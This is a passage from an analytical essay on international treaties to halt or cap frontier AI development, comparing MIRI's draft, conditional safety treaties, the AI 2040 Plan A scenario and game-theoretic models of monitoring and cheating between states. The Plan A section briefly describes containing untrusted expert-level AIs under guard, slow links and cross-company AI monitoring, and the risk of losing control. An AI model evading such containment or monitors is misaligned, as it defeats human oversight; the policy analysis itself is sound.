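Scher and colleagues think that if nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would take a couple of years to reach the point where the United States and China had stopped. They add that nobody knows how far superintelligence lies beyond that point. Suppose the leaders were two years away from it when they stopped, and the follower was two years behind them. At the leaders' old pace, the follower would build superintelligence four years after the halt began, two years later than the leaders would have built it without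 a halt. At half that pace it would take eight years, a delay of six, and at a quarter it would take sixteen, a delay of fourteen. Most of the value of the two-power deal therefore depends on how much the two can slow everyone else.

Cutting off new chips would not be enough. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $300 million, which many governments could afford. That many chips could finish a training run at the treaty's cap in little more than a day, and a run 300 times larger in a year. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI accepts that any state that already owns very large numbers of advanced chips has to join.

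Outsiders can also break the deal between the two powers. In the first section's assurance game, where mutual restraint was worth 4 and racing alone 3, a state needed to be 67% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If a third country broke out during the halt, mutual restraint would become worthless, while a power that had raced would stay ahead of the newcomer. A 10% chance of such a breakout lowers the expected value of mutual restraint to 3.6 and raises the confidence needed to 77%. At a 25% chance, mutual restraint is worth 3, the same as racing alone, so neither power has a reason to stop however much it trusts the other.

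MIRI's post describes several less dramatic problems. Members must pay to watch outsiders, and the bill is largest at the start, when few members share it. A member that wants to cheat can move its research to a country without inspectors. Researchers who lose their work may emigrate, and a few of them could greatly improve a small programme. Companies outside the agreement can undercut those inside, and those inside will then lobby their governments to stay out or leave.

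### Benefits, export controls and force

The main incentive to join under MIRI's plan is access to chips. Members could keep and use advanced chips under supervision, and poorer members would get computing time on the coalition's clusters, technical help and a discount on the costs of monitoring. Non-members would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. Their existing chips would wear out, and members could refuse to buy their AI services. Anyone from a member state who helped prohibited research abroad would break the law at home, and a researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue it would risk arrest.

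This could work well because the supply chain is so narrow, but the narrow supply chain also means that the United States and China cannot run the scheme alone. They need the Netherlands for lithography machines, South Korea for much of the specialised memory, and above all Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement in which Taiwan, though not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Beijing would have to accept a similar role for Taiwan in a treaty that China helped found.

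If denial fails, Article XII allows "protective actions". Except in emergencies, members must first try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. A single member may do this on "credible evidence", and the council reviews the action afterwards. MIRI presents the article as a way to avoid war. It argues that states that understood the danger would attack such projects anyway, and that the draft gives them other options to try first and limits what they may do.

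The threshold for force is lower than it sounds, because anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. Under the draft, a country outside the agreement that trained another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which is four times the cap, would therefore be a legitimate target.

Benefits and force can substitute for each other. Suppose a government values a successful secret project at 5 and a destroyed one at 0. If membership is worth 4 to it, the coalition has to stop more than one project in five to make joining the better choice. If membership is worth only 2, the coalition has to stop more than three in five. Offering smaller countries less would therefore require more sabotage and air strikes, and the later draft, with its two-member council, offers them less than the book's draft does.

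### Whether coercion is still assurance

Some outsiders may be in an assurance game, and the coalition could win them over by sharing its inspection results. For those in a prisoner's dilemma, it would have to change the payoffs through sanctions and sabotage. The MIRI plan combines an assurance deal between two powers with a policy of deterrence towards everyone else. The two are compatible, but evidence that Washington and Beijing want mutual restraint would not show whether deterrence will work on other states.

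The two parts also interfere with each other. A government that can find and destroy a data centre in a third country can probably do the same to its partner's. Jervis's point about offensive and defensive postures applies here, because cyber units and bombers look the same whichever target they are meant for. MIRI's researchers describe the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The wartime alliance of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union is the obvious example, but it faced an enemy that was already attacking, whereas an AI coalition would face a machine that doesn't exist yet and that any of its members might build.

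The rules in Article XII are meant to separate enforcement from aggression. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets, its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seize territory or overthrow a government, and it must end the operation once the danger has passed. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules, but the promise does not bind non-members. The draft also appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which many lawyers read as covering a response to an armed attack but not a strike against a laboratory.

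An aggressor could publish the same statement. In 2003 the United States justified its invasion of Iraq partly with intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Other governments could tell whether an attacker was obeying the ban on overthrowing a regime only by what it did afterwards, and by then they might already have responded. The council can act only when both of its members agree, so if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the council could not rule against it without an American vote.

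Requiring both powers to approve any attack on a third country would make enforcement easier to recognise, since neither would be likely to join an attack aimed at itself. It would also let each power block attacks on its friends. The draft doesn't require joint approval or oblige members to enforce the ban abroad. They need only assist reasonable measures or refrain from obstructing them. Scher and colleagues think fear of superintelligence will be enough to motivate enforcement, but each member would still prefer that others pay for the sanctions and take the risk of a strike.

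Having to declare data centres could also discourage governments from joining. The book's draft supports concentrating chips in a few places by citing the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran agreed to run its centrifuges at only two sites. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025, and the conflict did not end with those strikes. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treats this as proof that concentration makes breakout easier to stop. A government deciding whether to declare its data centres could as easily conclude that it would be giving its rivals a list of targets. The later draft omits the Iranian example here, and says that monitored sites would make chips easier to "disable", where the earlier draft said "destroy".

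### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows that two rivals can cooperate to restrain other states. It came into force in 1970, during the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and now has 191 parties. It spread slowly, and China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. The superpowers accepted less under the NPT than they would under a halt, because they kept their own arsenals. A halt would bind the United States and China too, which would remove non-nuclear states' decades-old complaint that the NPT treats them unequally.

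Four states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. By most accounts that is a good record, since many more countries could have built a bomb. But Scher and colleagues write that a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, even one exception would be a catastrophe, so MIRI's hope for adherence at least equal to the NPT's is not ambitious enough.

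The superpowers also made exceptions for their allies. In the 1980s the United States waived sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. An AI coalition would be tempted to do the same whenever a useful ally bought more chips than the agreement allowed.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993 the IAEA, relying partly on intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection to look for undeclared plutonium. North Korea responded by announcing that it would withdraw from the treaty, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, with China voting in favour, but North Korea kept building weapons. In 2024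 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

Scher and colleagues admit that the consequences of leaving the NPT were not enough to stop North Korea. Their MIRI draft lengthens the notice period from three months to a year, makes the departing state give up its chips and leaves it open to attack afterwards. The longer notice period would probably not stop a state that ignored the shorter one. More than three years passed between North Korea's withdrawal and its first nuclear test, and nobody used force, partly because its artillery could reach Seoul. Article XII of the draft would be weaker still against a country that already had nuclear weapons, such as Russia, India or Pakistan. A country can mine its own uranium, but almost none can make advanced AI chips, which gives the draft one advantage over the NPT.

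### Lost benefits, surveillance and the American lead

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP would give up the benefits of more capable general AI and hurt an industry on which financial markets depend. They reply that existing models would keep working, that narrow systems for medicine and science could still improve, and that governments accept heavy costs to prevent risks far smaller than a 10% chance of extinction, as they do in the nuclear industry. The argument depends on that 10% estimate. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and expected general AI to cure diseases that narrow systems could not might reasonably refuse a halt that could last for decades.

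Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair only if a company is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys it, which Scher and colleagues themselves doubt. They add that democracies already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would limit abuse. The draft promises informants asylum, but it lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews in which the researcher might speak up.

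The research ban makes some surveillance unnecessary. If training methods kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be able to train dangerous systems, and governments would have to monitor those computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong.

They reply that racing is more dangerous than giving up the American lead. This argument is more persuasive if the lead is about six months than if it is many years, as Bessent believes. An official who agrees with Bessent would think the United States was giving up much more and had less need for a deal.

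### A treaty that pauses only when a test fails

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a milder measure, a conditional AI safety treaty that would let development continue until a model looked dangerous. Its members would have to include the United States and China. Public bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, would choose a compute threshold. They would test models above that threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings, while accredited private auditors checked the developers' security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause.

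The treaty requires much less of its members at the start than the MIRI draft does. The United States could keep its lead for as long as its models passed their tests, and no member would have to give up chips or ban research. That would make the treaty easier to sign, and public concern after a failed test might make a pause easier to accept.

It is harder to verify, however, because a finding of unacceptable risk is a judgement, whereas inspectors can count chips and operations. An institute in the developer's own country would often have to make that judgement. The review explains that some tests need security clearances and deep access, so each institute may be able to carry them out only on models from its own country. The others would have to accept its results, and Beijing and Washington would each depend on a body in the other country to stop that country's companies. As of early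 2025 China had no official institute, although five organisations together did similar work. A government that wanted to race could follow every procedure and still find its own models acceptable.

The tests are also immature. The review quotes the British institute's view that the tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a failed test because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and a model that already has one is dangerous even if training stops. Their cap avoids that problem, but only by prohibiting many models that would have turned out to be harmless.

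The review prefers to bring in other countries through shared benefits and trade. It describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that certifies countries whose AI rules meet its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. These restrictions are unlikely to be mistaken for the first move in a war, but they would have little effect on a government that wanted superintelligence for its own use rather than for sale.

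## Capped progress with a scheduled pause

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI improves under a rising ceiling until 2035, stays at the level of the best human experts for five years, and reaches superintelligence in 2040. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project. The plan falls between the MIRI draft, which would stop new frontier training almost at once, and a conditional treaty, which would let training continue until a model failed a test.

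"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the economy grows about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a share of the proceeds.

### The timetable

If nobody intervened, companies in the scenario would build superintelligence in 2030. Instead the American president proposes joint regulation to Beijing in 2029, and both countries stop frontier development for a short time while they prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten, they have to take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the chips already in use, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, called whitesites, which the other side's auditors can inspect. The equipment that shows auditors what the chips are doing would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours reports that the group estimates the cost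 at a few billion dollars at first, plus 0.1 to 1% on the price of each new data centre.

Over the next year or two, the United States and China bring in other countries that have large AI programmes or are part of the chip supply chain, and the group becomes the Consortium. Each member regulates its own companies but can see what the other members' companies are doing.

The Consortium then raises the ceiling on what AI may do, at the same rate for everyone. It steers companies towards improving their models with more computing power and holds back new training methods. Kokotajlo thinks a larger model of a familiar kind is only slightly more dangerous than a smaller one, while a new kind of model may break the techniques that kept earlier ones safe. Governments can also destroy chips, but they can't make people forget a method. According to a supplement that Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's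 *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 25% to 100% a year after that. It keeps growing during the pause, which stops AI from becoming more capable but doesn't limit how much of it there is.

During the pause, billions of copies of expert-level AIs work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably want what their makers intend. The plan doesn't depend on these AIs being trustworthy. They would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies would watch everything they did. In a comment on the group's announcement, one reader found it hard to believe that people would still be in charge after years among millions of such systems. AI Futures Project supporters answered that if guards and monitors couldn't contain AI at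 that level, the Consortium should pause at a lower one. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

### Open research and the hidden project

The plan's most unusual demand is that companies publish nearly everything about how they build AI, including designs, training methods, alignment techniques and running logs from their research clusters. Customer conversations and the trained models would stay private. Kokotajlo argues that companies could cheat between monthly visits by government auditors, and could mislead a few officials about what an experiment is for. If the logs are public, a rival company has both the expertise to spot a dangerous project and a motive to report it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that."

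Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would be enough, and he thinks full transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. Publication is also supposed to slow the search for better methods, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy the same day. Critics replied that companies still gain from being first and that researchers like to publish. On a podcast, Romeo Dean accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

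Open research would help a cheat too. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station and supplies it with smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The scenario assumes that the world has some 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and that about half of them do AI research, so the hidden project has about 1/200 of the open projects' research compute. One reader took the branch to mean that the hidden project would reach expert level around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044, too late to matter.

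An allowance of 500,000 hidden chips is fairly generous. Davidson puts China's share of world compute before the deal at 8%, which would be 16 million of the 200 million chips. Hiding 500,000 would mean hiding about 3% of China's chips, twice the share that the group expects investigators to miss.

The same reader couldn't see why the project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies were about to do in one, when it could copy everyone's research. AI Futures Project staff answered that compute drives most progress, and that the Consortium holds back new methods partly so that there is less to copy. Another of the group's estimates, reported by Davidson, supports this answer: ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds when compute shrinks, a project with a two-hundredth of the compute would need roughly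 40 years to do one year of the leaders' work. Published methods would shorten that, but they would have to help a great deal to close the gap.

The estimate depends on the assumption that compute matters this much. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's introduction to the plan asked what would happen if a hidden team found a design closer to the human brain. The reply was that sudden jumps using far less compute than the frontier seem to be rare. Kokotajlo argues more generally that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should also think that today's giant data centres could do it in a few months, and so should fear the race even more. That is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold. If 500,000 chips were enough to reach superintelligence, Plan A would fail too.

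### Data centres that a rival can switch off

Ten years of building chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. If it collapsed in 2033, companies would have far more compute than in 2029, and a step that would once have taken a year might take a month. Under the plan, the two powers would therefore be able to destroy each other's new data centres, so that a collapse would put everyone back roughly where they were before the deal.

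The proposal combines two ways for each government to shut down the other's AI chips. Engineers could design the chips to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival government. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each side could seize the other's without attacking its home territory. The staff would probably destroy their chips to keep them out of enemy hands, which would also put them out of use. A Chinese missile strike on the data centres outside Washington would be much more likely to start a war than a seizure in Mongolia.

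The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in which states deter any rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. After Hendrycks complained that the scenario didn't cite this work, the group promised to add a footnote. The main difference is that in Plan A each government would agree in advance to be vulnerable.

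Canada and Mongolia are possible hosts for the data centres, and Kokotajlo would accept any other country that wanted the money and influence. One reader estimated Mongolia's entire grid capacity at about two gigawatts, roughly twice what a single recent training run used. AI Futures Project staff replied that new power stations would be built alongside the data centres. Politicians could be harder to persuade, since some who heard the idea would never put American data centres abroad and others would never trust a technical switch.

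These measures change the payoffs from the first section. Open research raises S, what a state gets when it keeps the deal and its rival cheats, because the rival has no secret methods. Finding most of the chips lowers T, the reward for cheating, by making a hidden project slow. Destroying the new data centres lowers T further and keeps R, the value of an open race, from falling below its 2029 level. All this depends on both sides being willing to use the switch after ten years of growth, and Davidson doubts that they would be.

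### What each side would give up

China gains more from open research than the United States does, because it has more to learn. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession by the United States and part of the reason China might sign. He adds that the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in compute.

According to figures Davidson takes from the plan, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8%. In 2040 the United States has 35% and China has 20%, with the rest in other countries. The US lead over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one.

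| Term of the deal | What Beijing gets | What Washington gets | Who is likelier to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their research | Methods it now has to copy or steal | A view of Chinese research | Washington |
| Both work under the same ceiling | Time for its companies to catch up | Time to work on safety | Washington |
| China's share of compute rises from 8% to 20% | A much stronger industry | A smaller lead than it has now | Washington |
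| The United States keeps more compute than China | A limit on the gap | A guaranteed lead | Beijing |
| Foreign auditors inspect data centres | Inspectors in American sites | Inspectors in Chinese sites | Beijing |
| Each side can disable the other's new data centres | A hold over the American economy | A hold over the Chinese economy | Either |

Friedman objected that an American negotiator would want to remove the terms that attract Beijing. Without them, China would be left with foreign inspectors and a permanent second place. Kokotajlo answers that the particular terms don't matter much to the plan, because governments would trade concessions until both could accept the result. He adds that anyone who finds his version too generous to China can propose a harsher one.

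Whether any terms would satisfy both depends on what each government expects from a race. Suppose that the two are competing for a prize worth 1 and that racing costs each of them an expected *k* in damage, whoever wins. A deal divides the prize. Each government signs if its share is larger than its own estimate of its chance of winning, minus *k*. Adding the two conditions shows that acceptable terms exist only when

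P(US) + P(China) < 1 + 2*k*

where each P is a government's estimate of its own chances. Say that Washington puts its chance at 90% and Beijing, believing that time is on its side, puts its own at 50%. If *k* is 0.1, Washington demands at least 0.8 of the prize and Beijing at least 0.4, so they can't agree. If both come to fear the race and *k* rises to 0.3, they demand 0.6 and 0.2, and any division that gives China between 20% and 40% will do. Fear of a catastrophe therefore makes room for a bargain, quite apart from what it does to the temptation to cheat.

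Beijing could also lose confidence. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously now and expect to win in the long run, and that they won't want a deal while they believe both. He hopes they will realise that the American advantage in chips is too large to overcome in the few years left. In the example, if Beijing's estimate of its chances fell from 50% to 10%, it would sign for almost any share, even with *k* at 0.1. But whatever lowered Beijing's estimate could also show Washington that it didn't need to offer open research or a fifth of the world's compute.

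*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, doubts that China will ever become so pessimistic. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants, industrial robots and most metals. It argues that a rising power would not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history just because it was a few months behind in one technology. Kokotajlo conceded that his account of China's motives is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but China would have less. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States is probably the less likely of the two to want a deal, because it is ahead.

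Chinese leaders may also judge the deal differently from the people they govern. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the scenario separates the interests of the president, Congress and the AI companies but treats "China" as a single actor. Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people far richer while reducing the power of the few officials who would decide whether to sign. Another commenter replied that those officials would lose even more if the United States reached superintelligence alone. This argument works only if the officials believe the United States is about to do so.

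Davidson is broadly sympathetic to the plan but has the opposite worry. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would have better algorithms and far more chips than it has now, as well as its existing strength in manufacturing. He thinks China might well win the race that followed, and that the likely result would be a single global dictator. He would like a version that kept today's balance between the two countries, but Beijing would be signing the deal to escape that balance.

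Kokotajlo later came to prefer regulating American companies first, which avoids some of the negotiation. He suggests requiring them to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training, instead of about half for each. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50%, and he expects China, as the follower, to slow as well. But the United States would have made some of its concessions before the talks began, so it would have less to offer in them.

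### Settling disputes

The LessWrong critique calls Plan A half a deal because the plan specifies how governments would watch and destroy each other's compute, but not how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed because they test each model before release and this one could acquire new abilities afterwards. The US president calls Xi Jinping, the two threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

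The critic objects that governments usually sign agreements to escape this sort of bargaining. World Trade Organization rules, for instance, give members a procedure for disputes that doesn't depend entirely on which of them is stronger. No government would want to put a large part of its economy within a rival's reach with no intermediate steps between complaint and destruction. The critic thinks such a procedure is missing because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

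Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that openness and case-by-case bargaining are already better than an unrestrained race. That is a fair defence of the plan's value, but it doesn't answer the critic's other point, that the lack of rules would make governments less willing to join.

Plan A could adopt the MIRI draft's double veto, so that the ceiling would rise only when both powers consented. But if they often disagreed, the ceiling would stay where it was and the plan would become the long halt that its authors want to avoid.

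Privacy is the critic's other large objection. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centres through which most of the economy would run. The plan would let companies run only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide under a promise to keep no record of what users type, and another 100 million under a weaker, probabilistic promise. The limit for everything else is 100 billion, so if all three limits were reached, about 0.1% of the compute would carry any privacy promise. The plan would also ban further releases of advanced models that people could run on their own machines.

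Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work without that ban and with much more private use, and that every alternative except a full shutdown looks worse for privacy. Another commenter doubted that the two governments would keep the privacy rules, since they would be free to write the terms and both would gain by dropping them. Washington and Beijing may find it easier to agree on terms that burden the public than on terms that burden one of them.

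### The case for a full shutdown

The authors call a complete halt Plan S and consider it a serious proposal that might even be better than theirs. Their main objection is that it would break down. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and the Iran deal barely two years. If a halt failed after fifty years, the race would resume with little gained from the delay. Open projects that continue can also stay ahead of a secret one, which would eventually overtake a country that had stopped. Chips and methods also improve until a university laboratory could train a dangerous model. A shutdown would also delay cures and other benefits. Kokotajlo says he would probably change sides if he became convinced that such agreements can last for decades.

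One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed making the deal's collapse less dangerous by having governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines inside those factories, and disperse the engineers. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed deal. The critic also thinks governments are much better at controlling physical objects than ideas. In the critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training technique, and companies in several countries copy it before a small American agency, busy with other complaints, persuades the president to act. The critic guesses that rules enforced this way could slow the discovery of new methods by a factor of two at most.

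Kokotajlo thought dismantling the chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could then be decisive, though it would be almost harmless in a world full of data centres. The critic answered that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably not run such a project, and that spies would probably find it if they did. Chips also wear out after about five years. A secret superintelligence would have no robots or drone factories to take over, whereas under Plan A it would have billions.

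The scenario's version of Plan S is weaker than this because it apparently lets chip production and research continue. Another commenter pointed out that the race would then restart with far more compute. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by restricting both chip production and research.

Supporters of a long halt also have to explain how the time would be used. Some hope the world will become more peaceful, just as France and Germany have become friendlier since 1926. Others want to use the decades to make people more intelligent, by genetic or other means, before anyone tries again to build AGI. Kokotajlo doubts that this could change a whole population in less than about 40 years, and points out that many of the people racing now are already very clever.

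Davidson proposes a compromise that reverses Plan A's priorities by freezing the building of chips and factories while letting methods improve slowly. Under Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Davidson adds that governments could start with his proposal and add chips later, but would be unlikely to agree to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of chips they already had. Kokotajlo called the proposal very reasonable and said he would be happy with it. He still prefers more chips, partly because the safest methods may use computing power inefficiently. For example, a world with ten times the chips could run an AI whose reasoning people can read, even if that AI needed ten times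 as much computing power.

War games give a little evidence on the choice between a bare limit and Plan A. The group has run about a hundred, and the ten or so that began with Washington and Beijing having informally agreed to something like the plan ended better on average. In roughly two of those ten, though, players limited compute without checking how companies used it, made little progress on alignment, and lost control of AI after a new administration lifted the limit. These games did not test whether the two governments would agree, because the organisers assumed that they would.

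### Relative gains and assurance

Trust alone would not end a dispute over who gains how much, because that is a bargaining problem. Even if Washington and Beijing were each certain that the other would honour any agreement, they could still disagree on whether companies should publish their research. Inspections can't settle that disagreement, but they make some trades possible. Beijing might accept a smaller share of the world's chips if it could check that the Americans were not using theirs to race.

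A government may also mind how much its rival gains. Suppose that, compared with racing, a deal is worth 6 to the United States and 9 to China, and that each subtracts some fraction *w* of the other's gain from its own. The United States then values the deal at 6 − 9*w* and signs only if *w* is below two thirds. With an even split of 7.5 each, both would sign at any *w* below 1. At 1, the two gains cancel out, and no terms can satisfy both. Moderate rivalry doesn't rule out a deal, but it pushes the terms towards equal gains, which are hard to arrange when one side has most of the algorithms and chips to give up.

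Once the two powers have settled the terms, each must still decide whether to keep them. That decision can be an assurance game, in which each prefers to comply as long as the other does. One commenter on the announcement argued that this is never true of a cap, because each power can gain an edge by building AI slightly more capable than the cap allows. If both feared AI more, the commenter argued, they would only set a lower cap and cheat on that.

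A small example with invented numbers shows how greater danger can shrink the gain from cheating on a cap without removing it. Two states each choose a level of capability. Each gains 4 per unit of its own capability, gains 2 per unit by which it leads (or loses 2 per unit by which it trails), and loses the square of the higher of the two levels to danger. The best common cap is 2, which gives each state 4. A state that secretly goes to 3 while the other stays at 2 gets 5. If the danger doubles, the best cap falls to 1, which gives each state 2, and a state that secretly goes to 1.5 while the other stays at 1 gets 2.5. The gain from cheating falls from 1 to 0.5.

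When adapted to cover a halt, the RAND model discussed earlier gave a milder result for capped development, because each country could choose only between a cautious pace and a fast one. If states can also cheat by small amounts, a cap needs penalties even when both would rather keep it than race. Countries do sometimes honour commitments against their immediate interest, as a reply in the thread suggested, but that gives a rival little assurance.

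Small breaches bring small gains, so the penalties needn't be enormous. For a model slightly over the limit, Kokotajlo suggests tariffs, export controls or leaving the offender out of the next Olympics. He doesn't propose that states destroy a rival's data centres and lose their own in return, which would be an absurd response to so small a breach.

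## Making cheating unattractive, and for how long

Tariffs might stop a state from training a model slightly over a cap, but they won't stop one that expects a secret project to give it a decisive lead. To be deterred, that state has to believe that its rivals would probably find the project and respond before its lead became decisive. According to a 1989 American paper on START, the US-Soviet talks on cutting long-range nuclear weapons, the government had to collect information, judge whether a breach mattered, and have countermeasures ready in time. Gan cites that paper in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the source of the payoff formulas used earlier, and asks how long a halt in AI development could meet the same standard.

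Gan takes the setting largely from Plan A and related estimates by the AI Futures Project. The leading country is six months ahead of the follower, and AI has just become good enough to automate the engineering side of AI research. Both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The danger is that one of them secretly starts improving its AI again.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

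Gan's follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research at speed *a*, and it copies the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. Copying is quick while the gap is wide and slows as less remains to copy. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, and *a* stays constant, the number of months the follower needs to catch up is

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

The ratio *δG*/*a* compares the follower's progress from copying with its progress from original research at the moment of the halt. When copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, the ratio is about 4 and catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

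Gan's model assumes the 12 months, though. Gan took that figure and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much copying would make both true. In the full version, where research also speeds up as AI improves, the answer is 81%. Nobody has measured the real share. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, matching that speed takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But at that pace the leader would have almost no time to respond to a surprise. Slowing down unilaterally can also make the world less safe. In one of Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the combined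 chance from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up just when AI is most dangerous.

A mutual halt can last longer than the 12 months available to a lone leader. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a full race, 29% if only the leader stops for 12 months, and 7% if both countries stop for 24 months. The 7% figure depends on a generous assumption that the first country to build AI better than the best human experts somehow ends the danger from the other country. If the follower's programme instead continues to the same level, the chance after a 24-month mutual halt is 79%.

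### When a threat to restart is believable

Detecting a secret project deters cheating only if the other country would respond. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back (C) and 1.0 if both race (R). If only one races, it gets 3.2 (T) and the other gets 0.6 (S). A government that discovers its rival is racing can restart its own work and get 1.0 instead of 0.6, so its threat to restart is believable.

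Under the general condition, a government restarts if the value it expects to recover exceeds the extra spending and the expected loss from added risk. In the example, full control over the other side is worth 4, so an equal share is worth 2, and a 60% chance of surviving the race reduces that to 1.2. Restarting requires 0.6 in extra spending. It also adds 20 percentage points to the risk of losing everything else the country values, which is worth 1, for an expected loss of 0.2. Since 1.2 is more than the total of 0.8, the government restarts.

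Greater fear of a race can reverse this. The risk from mutual racing is 40% in Gan's example but 80% in the simulation. At 80%, the leader would rather wait than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to race is empty and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the halt gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The deal then holds only until month 10.4, and something other than deterrence has to hold it together for the first six months.

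If a full race carries only a 28% risk, the threat to resume it is believable from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth much less. The two governments would therefore pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. In this model, a halt works best when the danger is large enough to be worth avoiding but small enough that the threat to resume is believable.

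### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month that it would produce about a country that was cheating. If a secret project takes *w* months to overtake the leader, the chance that inspectors find it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat gets 1.0 if they find it in time and 3.2 if they don't, while complying is worth 2.5. Cheating stops paying when the chance of timely discovery reaches

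(T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32%

With a 12-month window, deterrence takes 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That rate is surprisingly low because the cheat stands to lose a good deal. But deterrence works only on a government that makes the same calculation. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because a faction misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

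In Gan's example, a monitoring level of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A halt is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept *m* above 0.056. At the start, deterrence needs an *m* of only 0.032. The required level rises as the window shrinks, reaching 0.056 at 6.89 months. After that, neither country will accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

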